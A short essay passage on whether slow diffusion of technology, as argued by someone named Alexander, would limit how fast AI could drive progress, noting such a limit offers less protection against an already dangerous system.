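Slow adaptation could also slow the takeoff. Alexander notes that people usually have to work with one level of technology before they discover the next. If each level takes more than a year to spread, AI can't take us through a hundred levels in a year, however intelligent it is. But Alexander adds that technology already advances far faster than it did in ancient times, so the time each level needs is not fixed. If the limit holds, AI would outpace firms and workers by less than the fastest forecasts imply. The limit would give less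 protection against a system that was dangerous before its inventions had spread.
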